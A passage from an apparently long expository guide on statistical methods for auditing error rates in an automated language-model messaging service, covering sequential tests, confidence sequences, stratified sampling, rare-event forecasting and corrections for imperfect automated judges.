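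The sample size hardly depends on the batch size, so splitting the month into ten batches of 100,000, each with its own decision at the same risks, would require almost ten times as much reading. The auditors should therefore split a batch when something has changed that could affect the error rate, not simply to get more frequent results. They can limit the extra reading by testing a change on a few thousand real cases before it goes live.

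A change of model should also reset the record that the switching rules use. Ten accepted batches from the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so reduced inspection should stop until the new model's batches meet the criteria for it. The engineers therefore have to tell the auditors about changes. If an outside company can update the model, the contract should require it to give notice.

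### Deciding after every message

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, set out in *Sequential Analysis* (1947), extends double sampling by having auditors decide after each message whether to accept, reject or continue. They keep a running ratio, starting at 1, that compares how probable the results so far would be at the target rate and at the limit rate.

- A clean message has a probability of 99.98% at the target rate and 99.9% at the limit rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.9998 / 0.999 = 1.0008.
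- An error has a probability of 0.02% at the target rate and 0.1% at the limit rate, so it divides the ratio by 5.

With 5% risks, the auditors accept the batch when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19. If they find no errors, they accept after

ln(19) / ln(0.9998 / 0.999) = 2.9444 / 0.00080048 ≈ 3,679 messages

Each error postpones acceptance by about 2,012 messages, because it takes that many clean ones to offset dividing by 5. The auditors accept the batch after 5,690 messages if they find one error, and after 7,702 if they find two. They reject it if the second error appears within the first 344 messages or the third within the first 2,356.

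A clean batch needs more messages to pass here than under the plan with c = 0, which needs only 2,995. The plan with c = 4 is the fair comparison because it meets both risk limits. The average number of messages under Wald's test is as follows.

| Error rate | Fixed sample, c = 4 | Wald's test, average | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (target) | 9,151 | about 5,770 | 37% |
| 0.05% | 9,151 | about 8,020 | 12% |
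| 0.1% (limit) | 9,151 | about 3,990 | 56% |

The saving is small when the true rate is between the two rates, because the evidence favours neither for long. Some runs will go well past 9,151 messages, so the auditors need a cap. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the size of the corresponding single sample and applying its acceptance number. Because Wald's boundaries are approximate, the consumer's risk in this example is 5.1%, just over the intended 5%, and the producer's risk is only 2.9%.

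### An application to training data

Klie and colleagues applied acceptance sampling to data annotation, in which people label texts or images to train models. They found that an expert has to check up to 50% fewer labels under an acceptance plan than when estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

Their "strict" setting had a target of 1%, a limit of 3%, a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The "relaxed" setting had a target of 2%, a limit of 5%, a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. They simulated the audits 1,000 times on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. CoNLL 2003, in which people marked names in sentences, had errors in 6.42% of sentences. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, had errors in 2.01%.

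| Method | CoNLL, strict | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, sized for the target rate | 803 | 992 | 260 |
| Interval, sized for the limit rate | 1,389 | 1,993 | 501 |
| Single sample | 585 | 682 | 305 |
| Sequential test with a cap (average) | 92 | 462 | 155 |

The largest savings come from the sequential test rather than from acceptance sampling in general. In the relaxed setting on IMDB, a single sample saved nothing because it required 305 checks, while the smaller interval required 260. The sequential test gains less over a single sample when the true rate is in the indifference zone. It reduced the number of checks by 84% on CoNLL, where the rate was far above the strict limit, but by only 32% on IMDB, where the rate was between the strict target and limit. Klie and colleagues warn that if rates are often in this zone, sequential sampling may do no better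 than a single sample.

The comparison also somewhat favours acceptance sampling, which doesn't produce an error rate to publish. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, rejected acceptance sampling for this reason. They wanted an organisation to be able to tell customers how probable it was that fewer than 5% of its records were wrong, so they used a Bayesian calculation instead. The managers of the invented service could use a sequential test to decide about each month's messages and still combine several months' samples for an annual estimate. That estimate would need a method that accounts for the stopping rule, since an ordinary interval assumes a fixed sample size.

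### The cost of repeated looks

Wald's boundaries, unlike an ordinary 95% upper bound, allow for a decision after every message. Auditors who recalculate the 95% bound after each message and stop as soon as it falls below 0.1% give a bad service many chances to pass.

Tracking the number of errors from one stopping point to the next gives the probability of a false pass. A service whose error rate is exactly 0.1% passes at the first point, after 2,995 clean messages, 5% of the time. To pass at the second, after 4,742 messages with one error, it must have exactly one error in the first 2,995 (15.0%) and none in the next 1,747 (17.4%), which adds 2.6 percentage points. Repeating this calculation for later stopping points gives these totals.

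| Auditors prepared to read up to | Chances to pass | Probability of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 messages | 1 | 5.0% |
| 4,742 | 2 | 7.6% |
| 6,294 | 3 | 9.4% |
| 9,151 | 5 | 11.9% |
| about 15,700 | 10 | 15.6% |

With no maximum, the probability keeps rising towards 100%, though very slowly. This happens even with honest auditors if a dashboard shows the current bound and a manager ends the audit when the number looks good.

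Spencer and Kevan de Lopez found the same problem in their own procedure. In their example, an organisation with 300 records can stop after checking 50 with no errors, or 77 with one error, and claim an error rate below 5%. Having several stopping points increases the chance of a false claim, but they calculate that it stays below 10% in a version with at most 103 checks. They consider this acceptable for advertising, and suggest removing some of the stopping points where it isn't. The service's managers should accept less risk when the errors are wrong payment dates.

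### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a stated probability, such as 95%, so auditors can check the results after each message and stop at any point, for any reason.

One way to construct it is as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 pound and bets against the claim that the error rate is 0.1%. After a clean message, her money grows by the factor 0.9998 / 0.999, and after an error she keeps one fifth of it. These are the same factors as in Wald's test. If the error rate really is 0.1%, the bet is fair, because her average multiplier per message is

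0.999 × (0.9998 / 0.999) + 0.001 × (0.0002 / 0.001) = 0.9998 + 0.0002 = 1

If the rate is higher, she loses on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 pound, plays only fair or losing games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. So if she reaches 20 pounds, the auditors can rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, however often they have looked. Repeating the bet against every other possible rate gives the confidence sequence, which at each moment consists of the rates not yet ruled out.

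If the auditors find no errors, the gambler reaches 20 pounds after 3,743 messages. Being able to check the results at any time therefore requires about 750 more messages than a fixed sample of 2,995. The 0.02% in the formula is the auditors' guess at the true error rate. If the guess is poor, the gambler wins more slowly, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

Election auditors can use the same method to check a machine count against paper ballots. Suppose the machines report that one of two candidates won with 55% of the votes. The auditors draw ballots at random and multiply a running total by 1.1 for each vote for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each vote for the reported loser. They continue until the total reaches 20 or they have counted every ballot by hand. If the election was really a tie, these factors average 1, so the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the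 chance is smaller still if the reported loser really won. If the reported result is right, the total reaches 20 after roughly 600 ballots on average.

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, applied such a test to bills for using language models. Companies charge per token, a word or piece of a word, and the same text can be divided into more or fewer tokens. A dishonest company could therefore report more tokens than its model produced. The auditor sends the company a series of prompts, compares each reported token count with the count expected from the model's own probabilities, and updates a running total. The auditor accuses the company if the total exceeds 20, so an honest company has at most a 5% chance of ever being accused. In experiments with several open models and ways of cheating, the test caught the cheating within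 about 70 outputs.

An audit of the service will likely take longer to give an answer than a billing audit, in which every output can add evidence of overcharging. When errors are rare, nearly all messages are clean at both the acceptable and unacceptable error rates, so each clean message provides very little evidence about which rate applies.

### Checking a continuous stream

Some services send messages all day, so they have no natural batches, and their managers want to react before the month ends. Harold Dodge published a plan for this situation, which quality engineers call CSP-1, in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943).

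1. Check every item until i in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a randomly chosen fraction f of the items.
3. On finding an error, return to step 1.

The inspector corrects every error found. To calculate how much work this takes, let p be the error rate and q = 1 − p. The full checking in step 1 lasts for an average of (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i) items. Step 2 lasts for an average of 1 / (f × p) items, of which the inspector checks a fraction f. Combining the two phases gives the share of all items that the inspector checks,

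F = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i)

and the average error rate among items that go out is p × (1 − F).

For the invented service, take i = 3,000 and f = 1%.

| Error rate before checking | Share of messages checked | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.8% | 0.020% |
| 0.05% | 4.3% | 0.048% |
| 0.1% | 16.9% | 0.083% |
| 0.12% | 27.0% | 0.088% |
| 0.2% | 80.4% | 0.039% |
| 0.3% | 98.8% | 0.004% |

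The last column never exceeds about 0.088%, so this plan keeps the long-run average below the 0.1% limit whatever the model does. At the target rate, reviewers read about 18,000 messages a month, twice as many as under the batch plan with c = 4, but they correct errors before the messages go out and can respond to a fault on the day it appears.

The plan is hard to staff. If the error rate rises to 0.3%, reviewers have to read almost everything, which takes about 200 people. Without enough reviewers, messages pile up or someone suspends the plan. The outgoing rate in that row also stays low only because people do so much checking, which makes it hard to see that the model is failing. A limit on how long full checking can last deals with both problems. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, a later standard, allows the government to stop accepting a product when faults lead to long periods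 of full checking, until the supplier has removed the causes.

The plan also reacts only after some errors have gone out. During the sampling phase, the inspector sees one error in a hundred, so an average of 99 errors go out before the first is caught, whatever the error rate. If a faulty update raises the rate to 1%, those 99 errors go out within about 10,000 messages, or about seven hours at the service's volume. Raising f to 5% cuts the average to 19 errors, but reviewers must then read at least 50,000 messages a month. Managers can also require a return to full checking after every change of model, prompt, template or data source, without waiting for the first error.

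### Wheeler's criticism

The statistician Donald Wheeler objects to relying on acceptance sampling at all. In *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, Wheeler (2014) points out that every decision about a batch extrapolates from measured items to unmeasured ones. In the discussion below the article, he adds that finding out about quality afterwards is never as good as knowing what happened during production. He writes that one plant "essentially rolled the dice" when it made 2,400 pieces a minute, checked six of them every half-hour, and accepted the other 72,000 or so if all six were good.

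The example is a strong case against that plan, because with six pieces and c = 0, a half-hour in which 10% of the pieces were faulty would still pass 53% of the time. But users can see this weakness in the operating characteristic curve before they adopt the plan, and a plan with an adequate sample avoids it. The service's plan with c = 4, for example, passes 5% of batches at the limit rate.

A deeper version of the objection applies to large samples too. Suppose each message independently has the same 0.02% chance of being an error every month. The number of errors in the sample then can't help predict the number in the rest of the batch. The plan with c = 4 still rejects 3.9% of batches, but their unread messages contain about 198 errors on average, the same as in accepted batches. Checking the unread messages in rejected batches would therefore correct no more errors, on average, than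 checking those in the same number of accepted batches.

Acceptance sampling is useful when error rates differ between batches, because the sample can then distinguish good batches from bad ones. Error rates in automated messages often do differ, since an update to the model or a broken link to the database can multiply them overnight. Sampling also gives outsiders a test that doesn't depend on the supplier's account of its own process, which matters when the supplier has problems to hide.

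Wheeler is right that the sample shouldn't be the only source of information. When a reader suggested that suppliers send a chart of the production run with each batch, he agreed. The service can do something similar by spreading its 9,151 messages over the month, about 300 a day, and plotting the errors by date and prompt version. At the target rate, the auditors should see an error about every 16 days. Three in one day would be a reason to stop and look for a cause immediately, even though the plan allows four in a month.

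## Searching for rare errors

The invented service's monthly sample of 9,151 messages gives its managers almost no information about critical errors. If the service makes 10 critical errors a month, which is the limit, the sample contains an average of 0.09 of them and has none 91% of the time. Even at 100 a month, ten times the limit, the sample has none 40% of the time. Supporting the limit would require reading 299,572 messages without finding a critical error, which would still leave 70% of the month's messages unread.

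Auditors can do better if they read more of the messages that are likely to be wrong. They need a score for each message, which might come from a checker, the model's stated confidence, or a simple rule such as whether the message mentions a deadline. Even an inaccurate score can help if it separates groups of messages with different error rates and the auditors correct for having used it to choose messages.

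### Correcting for unequal selection

Suppose 1,000 of the month's 1,000,000 messages contain a major error. A checker flags 90% of these messages (its sensitivity) and 2% of the 999,000 sound ones (its false-positive rate).

| Group | Messages | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,880 | 900 | 4.31% |
| Not flagged | 979,120 | 100 | 0.0102% |

The auditors read 1,000 random flagged messages and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and find 43 errors, all in flagged messages. Dividing 43 by 2,000 would give an error rate of 2.15%, more than 21 times the true rate of 0.1%, because flagged messages make up half of the sample but only 2% of the batch.

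The stratified estimator corrects this by weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of the batch:

estimated rate = W₁ × k₁/n₁ + W₂ × k₂/n₂

Here W is the share, k is the number of errors found, and n is the number of messages read. The result is 0.02088 × 43/1,000 + 0.97912 × 0/1,000, or 0.090%. The estimator is unbiased because the batch's error rate is the weighted average of the group rates, and a random sample within each group gives an unbiased estimate of that group's rate.

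When messages have different selection probabilities, the auditors can use inverse-probability weighting. They count an error that had probability pᵢ of entering the sample as 1/pᵢ errors. On average, each error in the batch then contributes pᵢ × 1/pᵢ = 1 to the total, so the expected total is the true number of errors. This works only if the auditors know every pᵢ and none is zero. Errors in messages that could never be sampled add nothing to the estimate.

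An unbiased estimate can still be poor. In the example, an error in a flagged message counts as 20.88 errors and one in an unflagged message as 979.12. The 43 errors found in flagged messages give an estimate of 898. About one time in ten, the unflagged sample would contain an error, and the estimate would rise to nearly 1,900.

A better split of the sample reduces these swings. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance by making each group's sample proportional to W × √(r × (1 − r)), where r is the group's error rate. For the service, this means taking 30% of the sample from the flagged messages. With a sample of 10,000 messages, the standard error of the estimated number of errors is about 140, compared with 316 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would have to be about five times as large to match it. The rule requires error rates that the auditors don't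 know yet, but they can use last month's.

### A two-stage audit

The service also wants to find and correct its errors, so it may prefer to read every flagged message. This takes about 700 hours, or a month's work for four people, and finds 900 of the 1,000 errors. A random sample of the same size would contain about 21 errors.

The auditors then draw a random sample from the unflagged messages to estimate how many errors the checker missed. If the sample contains no errors, they can put an upper bound on the missed errors and therefore a lower bound on the checker's sensitivity.

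| Clean unflagged messages | Upper bound on missed errors | Lower bound on sensitivity | Chance of a clean sample if 100 errors remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,730 | 8% | 97% |
| 2,995 | 979 | 48% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 293 | 75% | 36% |
| 20,000 | 147 | 86% | 13% |

Even if auditors find no errors in a sample of 2,995 unflagged messages, the checker could still be missing half of all errors. Larger samples can give tighter bounds, but they are also more likely to contain an error. If auditors find one error in a sample of 10,000, the upper bound on missed errors is about 460, higher than if they had found none.

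Lawyers use the same procedure, which they call an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, software sorts millions of documents into those that may be relevant and those the lawyers can set aside. Reviewers then read a random sample of the documents set aside, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. The service's checker leaves errors in 0.01% of unflagged messages, but a useless checker that flagged 20,880 messages at random would leave them in only 0.1%. In either case, a manager could report that at least 99.9% of unflagged messages are sound. It is more useful to compare the number of errors found with the estimated number missed, which are 900 and 100 for the real checker and 21 and 979 for the useless one.

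The two-stage audit is much better at finding critical errors than at showing that few remain. If there are 10 critical errors and the checker is as sensitive to them as to other errors, reviewers find nine. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10 others remain, they would need to review about 254,000 unflagged messages without finding a critical error.

### When the model is confidently wrong

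A model's stated confidence is a score that is easier to obtain than a separate checker's verdict. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this score on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model had to state the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers grouped the answers into up to five confidence bands, then simulated 5,000 audits at each of several sample sizes. In each audit, the estimator used only the labels of the sampled answers.

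GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. With 200 labels, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated accuracy was as follows.

| How the 200 labels were divided | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equally among the bands | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 2.46 points |
| By Neyman allocation, using the true rates | 2.41 points |

A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Stratifying in proportion therefore saved roughly a fifth of the labels, but an equal split did worse than a simple random sample. Most answers were in one or two bands, and the equal split used labels on bands that hardly affected the total. The saving from proportional stratifying was modest partly because a fifth of the answers were wrong. Stratifying saves far more when errors are rare and a score separates them well, as the service's checker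 does.

Models often overstated their confidence. On a second test, with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by as much as 59.6 percentage points. Overconfidence doesn't bias the stratified estimate, because auditors use confidence only to form the bands and still sample at random within each one. But Choi and colleagues warn that an audit of only low-confidence answers underrepresents confident errors. They ran no separate experiment on this.

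A small study suggests that auditing only a model's less confident answers could miss many errors. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 532 yes-or-no factual questions. The model got 36.1% of them wrong, and 21.1% of all its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. An auditor who read only the answers below 80% confidence would have missed 58% of the errors.

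Okutomi also looked for a way to detect these errors. He added small random disturbances to the questions as three open models processed them, and measured how far the models' internal states moved. They moved about as far for confidently wrong answers as for confidently right ones. The test is weak evidence because it used only 40 questions of each kind and sorted them by GPT-4.1 mini's answers, not by those of the models he disturbed. Still, auditors shouldn't assume that a confident error will produce an unstable answer, and they should keep sampling the confident group.

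### Leaving out messages that cannot be wrong

If the auditors can prove that a share s of the batch contains no errors, they can sample only the remainder and multiply its error rate by 1 − s to estimate the rate for the whole batch. When errors are rare, the sample needed for a given precision is slightly less than 1 − s times the size needed when sampling the whole batch.

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, measured the gain in a different setting, estimating how often small changes to the stored weights of GPT-2, an early language model, would alter its predictions. Depending on the test, they proved that 82% to 96.5% of cases were harmless. Sampling only the remaining cases required 82.3% to 96.7% fewer queries for the same expected squared error.

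Their 95% upper bounds improved less, by factors of 1.12 to 4.58. An upper bound is the true rate plus an allowance for chance, and better sampling can reduce only the allowance. The improvement was therefore smallest in the largest samples, where the allowance was already small.

The service could search for critical errors with a much smaller sample if it could prove that most of its messages cannot contain them. Suppose it assembles 950,000 of its messages from fixed sentences that cannot mention an appeal, an accusation or the loss of a benefit. Any critical errors must then be among the other 50,000. If there are 10, a random sample of about 13,000 of these messages has a 95% chance of containing at least one, compared with a sample of 259,000 when the errors could be anywhere. Reading the 13,000 messages takes about 430 hours, which is work for fewer than three people. The auditors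 need proof that the excluded messages are safe, rather than a belief that they are, because those messages have no chance of being selected and the sample would miss any critical errors among them.

### Forecasting from small tests

Auditors can also learn more from each case by running it many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a file that produced a sound message on one run could produce an ungrounded one on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that a given input produces a given bad output. Auditors can measure this probability even when it is small, and the highest values in a small test can help predict the worst case in a large deployment.

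The method has three steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test input and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in deployment.

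For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 files, one file in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of files grows tenfold. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. The model would then have a probability of about 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or 6.5%, of making the bad claim each time it writes about the worst file in a million, even though that claim might never have appeared in the test.

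Jones and colleagues mostly tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some misses were large. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when users change what they ask.

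Later tests were less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper explains that the method can fail badly when deployment includes a kind of input too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one in 50,000 of the service's files has an unusual combination of surnames that causes the model to make errors. A test of 1,000 files has a 2% chance of including such a file, but a month's batch contains about 20. A line fitted to the ordinary files would not predict the results for these. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but a service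 that buys its model from another company may be unable to train it this way.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to measure small probabilities directly. On small models, importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling applies inverse-probability weighting to a model by making the rare output more common, then weighting each result to undo the change.

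Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and the method also worked for hallucination rates. It could replace the proxies that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly proposes using its estimates for single rare events as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

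These methods are most useful to the service before launch, when engineers can generate thousands of drafts that nobody will receive. A forecast can direct engineers to dangerous files, but it can't establish that the critical error rate is below 1 in 100,000, because it depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data.

### The limit of a clean test

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when a clean test of feasible size stops being informative. The work is a single-author preprint from a security company's research group, but the derivation is short enough to check. It compares two hypotheses, that the error rate is p and that it is half of p. Each clean message multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is about 1 − p/2 when p is small. After n clean messages, the odds have changed by a factor of about

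exp(−n × p/2)

To halve the odds, n × p/2 must be at least ln 2, so p must be at least 1.39/n. With 100,000 independent trials, the most Kaur considers feasible, p must be at least about 1.4 in 100,000. If p is lower, even a perfect result leaves the odds above half their original value.

The service's critical limit, 1 in 100,000, is just below this boundary. A manager who thinks the rate is equally likely to be at the limit or at half of it could have 20 people spend a month reading 100,000 messages. If all the messages were clean, the probability that the rate is at the limit would fall only from 50% to 38%.

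The boundary depends on the settings. Distinguishing a rate from zero takes half as many messages as distinguishing it from half that rate. If the lower rate is zero and the odds must fall to a twentieth, the formula gives 299,572 messages, the same as the ordinary 95% bound. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is a special case of the rule of three. The paper adds a way to decide, before a test, whether its result could matter.

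The required change in the odds can be based on how harmful each mistake would be. If releasing a bad system is 100 times as bad as delaying a good one, and the system is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the odds that it is bad must fall to 1 in 100. At an error rate of 0.01%, this takes 92,096 clean trials. At the service's critical limit, it takes about 921,000, nearly a full month's messages.

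At such low rates, a single error is stronger evidence than a clean sample. If the monthly sample of 9,151 contains no critical errors, the odds that the true rate is at the limit rather than half the limit fall by less than 5%, whereas one critical error almost doubles them. The managers should therefore investigate any critical error in the sample at once, even though one error proves little about the exact rate.

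Kaur also shows that a test designed to provoke failure can be far more informative than more random trials. If a team of testers would find a fault 90% of the time in a bad system and 10% of the time in a good one, one attempt that finds no fault is as informative as about 4,400 clean trials at an error rate of 0.1%. But the testers have to measure the 90% on a system known to have the fault. A hundred probes that each depend on the previous one count as a single attempt.

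Engineers found a similar limit for aircraft software decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered requirements such as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A single system would have to run for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish reliability at that level.

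Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the argument in Bayesian terms in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If testers begin with no strong beliefs and a program runs for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 100,000 clean messages, there would be a 50% chance that the service's next 100,000 are clean and a 9% chance that its next million are. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice or experience with similar programs could provide the additional confidence needed.

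The service's problem is milder than that of aircraft software at the billion-hour level, which lacks enough trials. The service produces a million trials a month, so a third of one month's output could support its critical limit, but it doesn't have enough people to read that much.

### Evidence from outside the sample

If a sample can't support the critical limit, the service can make critical errors less likely. The most direct way is to restrict which claims the model's output may contain. For example, the output could include where to find an appeal deadline but not whether the deadline has passed. Letting a model decline to answer has a similar effect. When Okutomi allowed GPT-4.1 mini to abstain, confident errors fell from 21.1% of questions to 2.8%, but the model answered only 43% of them. Declining that often would leave an office's staff with many more telephone calls.

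Where people need the information, the service can use a template in which the model chooses among approved sentences and ordinary software copies the date from a verified field in the case database. Engineers can test the copying exhaustively and block any message whose date differs from the field. Errors are still possible if the model chooses the wrong sentence or the database is wrong. A filter that searches free text for words such as "appeal" is weaker than a template, because it would miss a sentence like "it is too late to contest this". The auditors should sample the messages that pass the filter to look for such cases.

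These restrictions also make it practical to check every message that could contain a critical claim. Reading all 50,000 takes about ten people. If templates reduce the check to whether the model chose the right sentence, and each check takes half a minute, two or three people can do it. Human reviewers miss some errors too, but they now look at every message where a critical error could occur.

Incident reports cover the whole batch without sampling. Suppose recipients report one critical error in five. If the service made 10 critical errors a month, the chance of receiving no reports in two months would be 0.8^20, or 1.2%, so silence would be good evidence that the rate is lower. But if recipients report only one in fifty, the chance is 67%, and silence is very weak evidence. Auditors can estimate the reporting rate by checking how many of the errors they found themselves in delivered messages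 had already drawn a complaint from the recipient. They should estimate it separately for critical errors if they have found enough, because recipients may report those less often.

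## Using an automated checker that makes mistakes

When a checker only selects messages for people to read, those people catch its false alarms. Reporting the checker's own count without human review would be much cheaper, since a language model can read a million messages in a month, but that count depends on the checker's error rate as well as the service's.

### From the flagged share to the error rate

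A checker flags the errors it catches and the sound messages it mistakes for errors. If r is the error rate, s the checker's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the share of messages flagged is

F = s × r + f × (1 − r)

The invented service's checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it flags 0.090% + 1.998% = 2.088% of messages. A manager who reported this as the error rate would overstate it 21 times. Solving the equation for r removes the bias:

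r = (F − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.1%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction is exact if the managers know s and f exactly. If the service made no errors at all, the checker would still flag 2.000% of its messages, so all the evidence about the error rate lies in a gap of 0.088 percentage points. The managers have to measure f by running the checker on messages that people have found to be sound. With 2,000 such messages, the standard error of f is

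√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) = 0.31 percentage points

which is more than three times the gap. If the measured f is one standard error too low, the corrected error rate is 0.45%, or 4,500 errors a month. If it is one standard error too high, the corrected rate is below zero. Reducing the standard error to half the gap takes about 100,000 labelled messages. People could test the 0.1% limit directly by reading 2,995.

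Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for language-model judges and add a confidence interval. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of messages the checker reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound messages and errors in the calibration set. With n = 1,000,000, m₀ = 2,000 and m₁ = 100, the middle term accounts for 99.8% of the total. More checker verdicts would therefore hardly help, and neither would more examples of errors. If the true sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would only be off by about a tenth.

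The method works well when errors are common. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy from 0% to 100%. The interval based on the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies.

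### A test with a shifted threshold

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into an accept-or-reject test. The test uses a small calibration set labelled by both humans and the checker, and a large set labelled only by the checker.

1. Estimate s and f from the calibration set.
2. Shift the limit. A service exactly at the limit rate a would have a flagged share of a′ = f + (s − f) × a. For the limit on major errors, a′ is 2.088%.
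3. Calculate the standard error of the comparison, which is the square root of a′(1 − a′)/n + a² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/m₀. The first term allows for chance in the large set, and the other two for uncertainty about the checker.
4. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the shifted limit. This is the pass mark for a 5% risk of approving a bad system.
5. Accept the system if its flagged share is below the pass mark.

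With 2,000 sound messages and 100 errors in the calibration set, the standard error for the service is 0.313 points and the pass mark is 2.088% − 0.515% = 1.573%. The checker flags 2% of messages even if none is an error, so a perfect service would pass only about 9% of the time, when the calibration happened to overestimate the false-alarm rate f. A service at the limit would pass 5% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the two. With 100,000 calibration labels, the perfect service would pass about 60% of the time, whereas it would always pass a hand audit of 2,995 messages.

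Feng and colleagues tested their method in easier conditions than the service's. In their simulations, the limit was 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 checker labels. The service's checker would flag a share of outputs 22 percentage points higher for a system at that limit than for an error-free one, which is 250 times the gap the service has to detect. They also tested the method on models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and on a chatbot's answers to unsafe requests. The method kept false approvals at about the intended 5%. It approved good systems more often than a test using only the human labels did, provided the checker was accurate enough.

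Their paper gives a formula for how accurate a checker must be. For a service at its target error rate of 0.02% and a limit of 0.1%, a checker with 90% sensitivity can't do better than direct reading, even if it never flags a sound message. It would have to catch more than 96% of errors, because a random calibration sample from a service with so few errors contains too few to measure sensitivity well.

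In the experiments, an "oracle" version of the test that knew the checker's true error rates beat every practical method. For the invented service, knowing s and f exactly would shrink the standard error to 0.014 points, and a service at its target rate would pass more than 99.9% of the time. The managers therefore have enough verdicts with a million, but they need more precise estimates of the checker's error rates.

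They could narrow this gap by assuming a range for s and f, such as a false-positive rate between 1.9% and 2.1%. Feng and colleagues found that more good systems pass the test under such assumptions. If the assumed range is wrong, however, bad systems may pass more than 5% of the time. This can also happen if the managers compare several checkers on the calibration set and then reuse that set for the test.

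### Is the guarantee a finite-sample one?

Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of a false approval is at most 5% plus a remainder of unstated size that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe, which would hold for the actual number of labels. The proof relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the calibration set contains few errors. A random sample of 2,000 messages from a service at the 0.1% limit contains two errors on average. About one such sample in seven contains none, in which case the checker's sensitivity can't be estimated.

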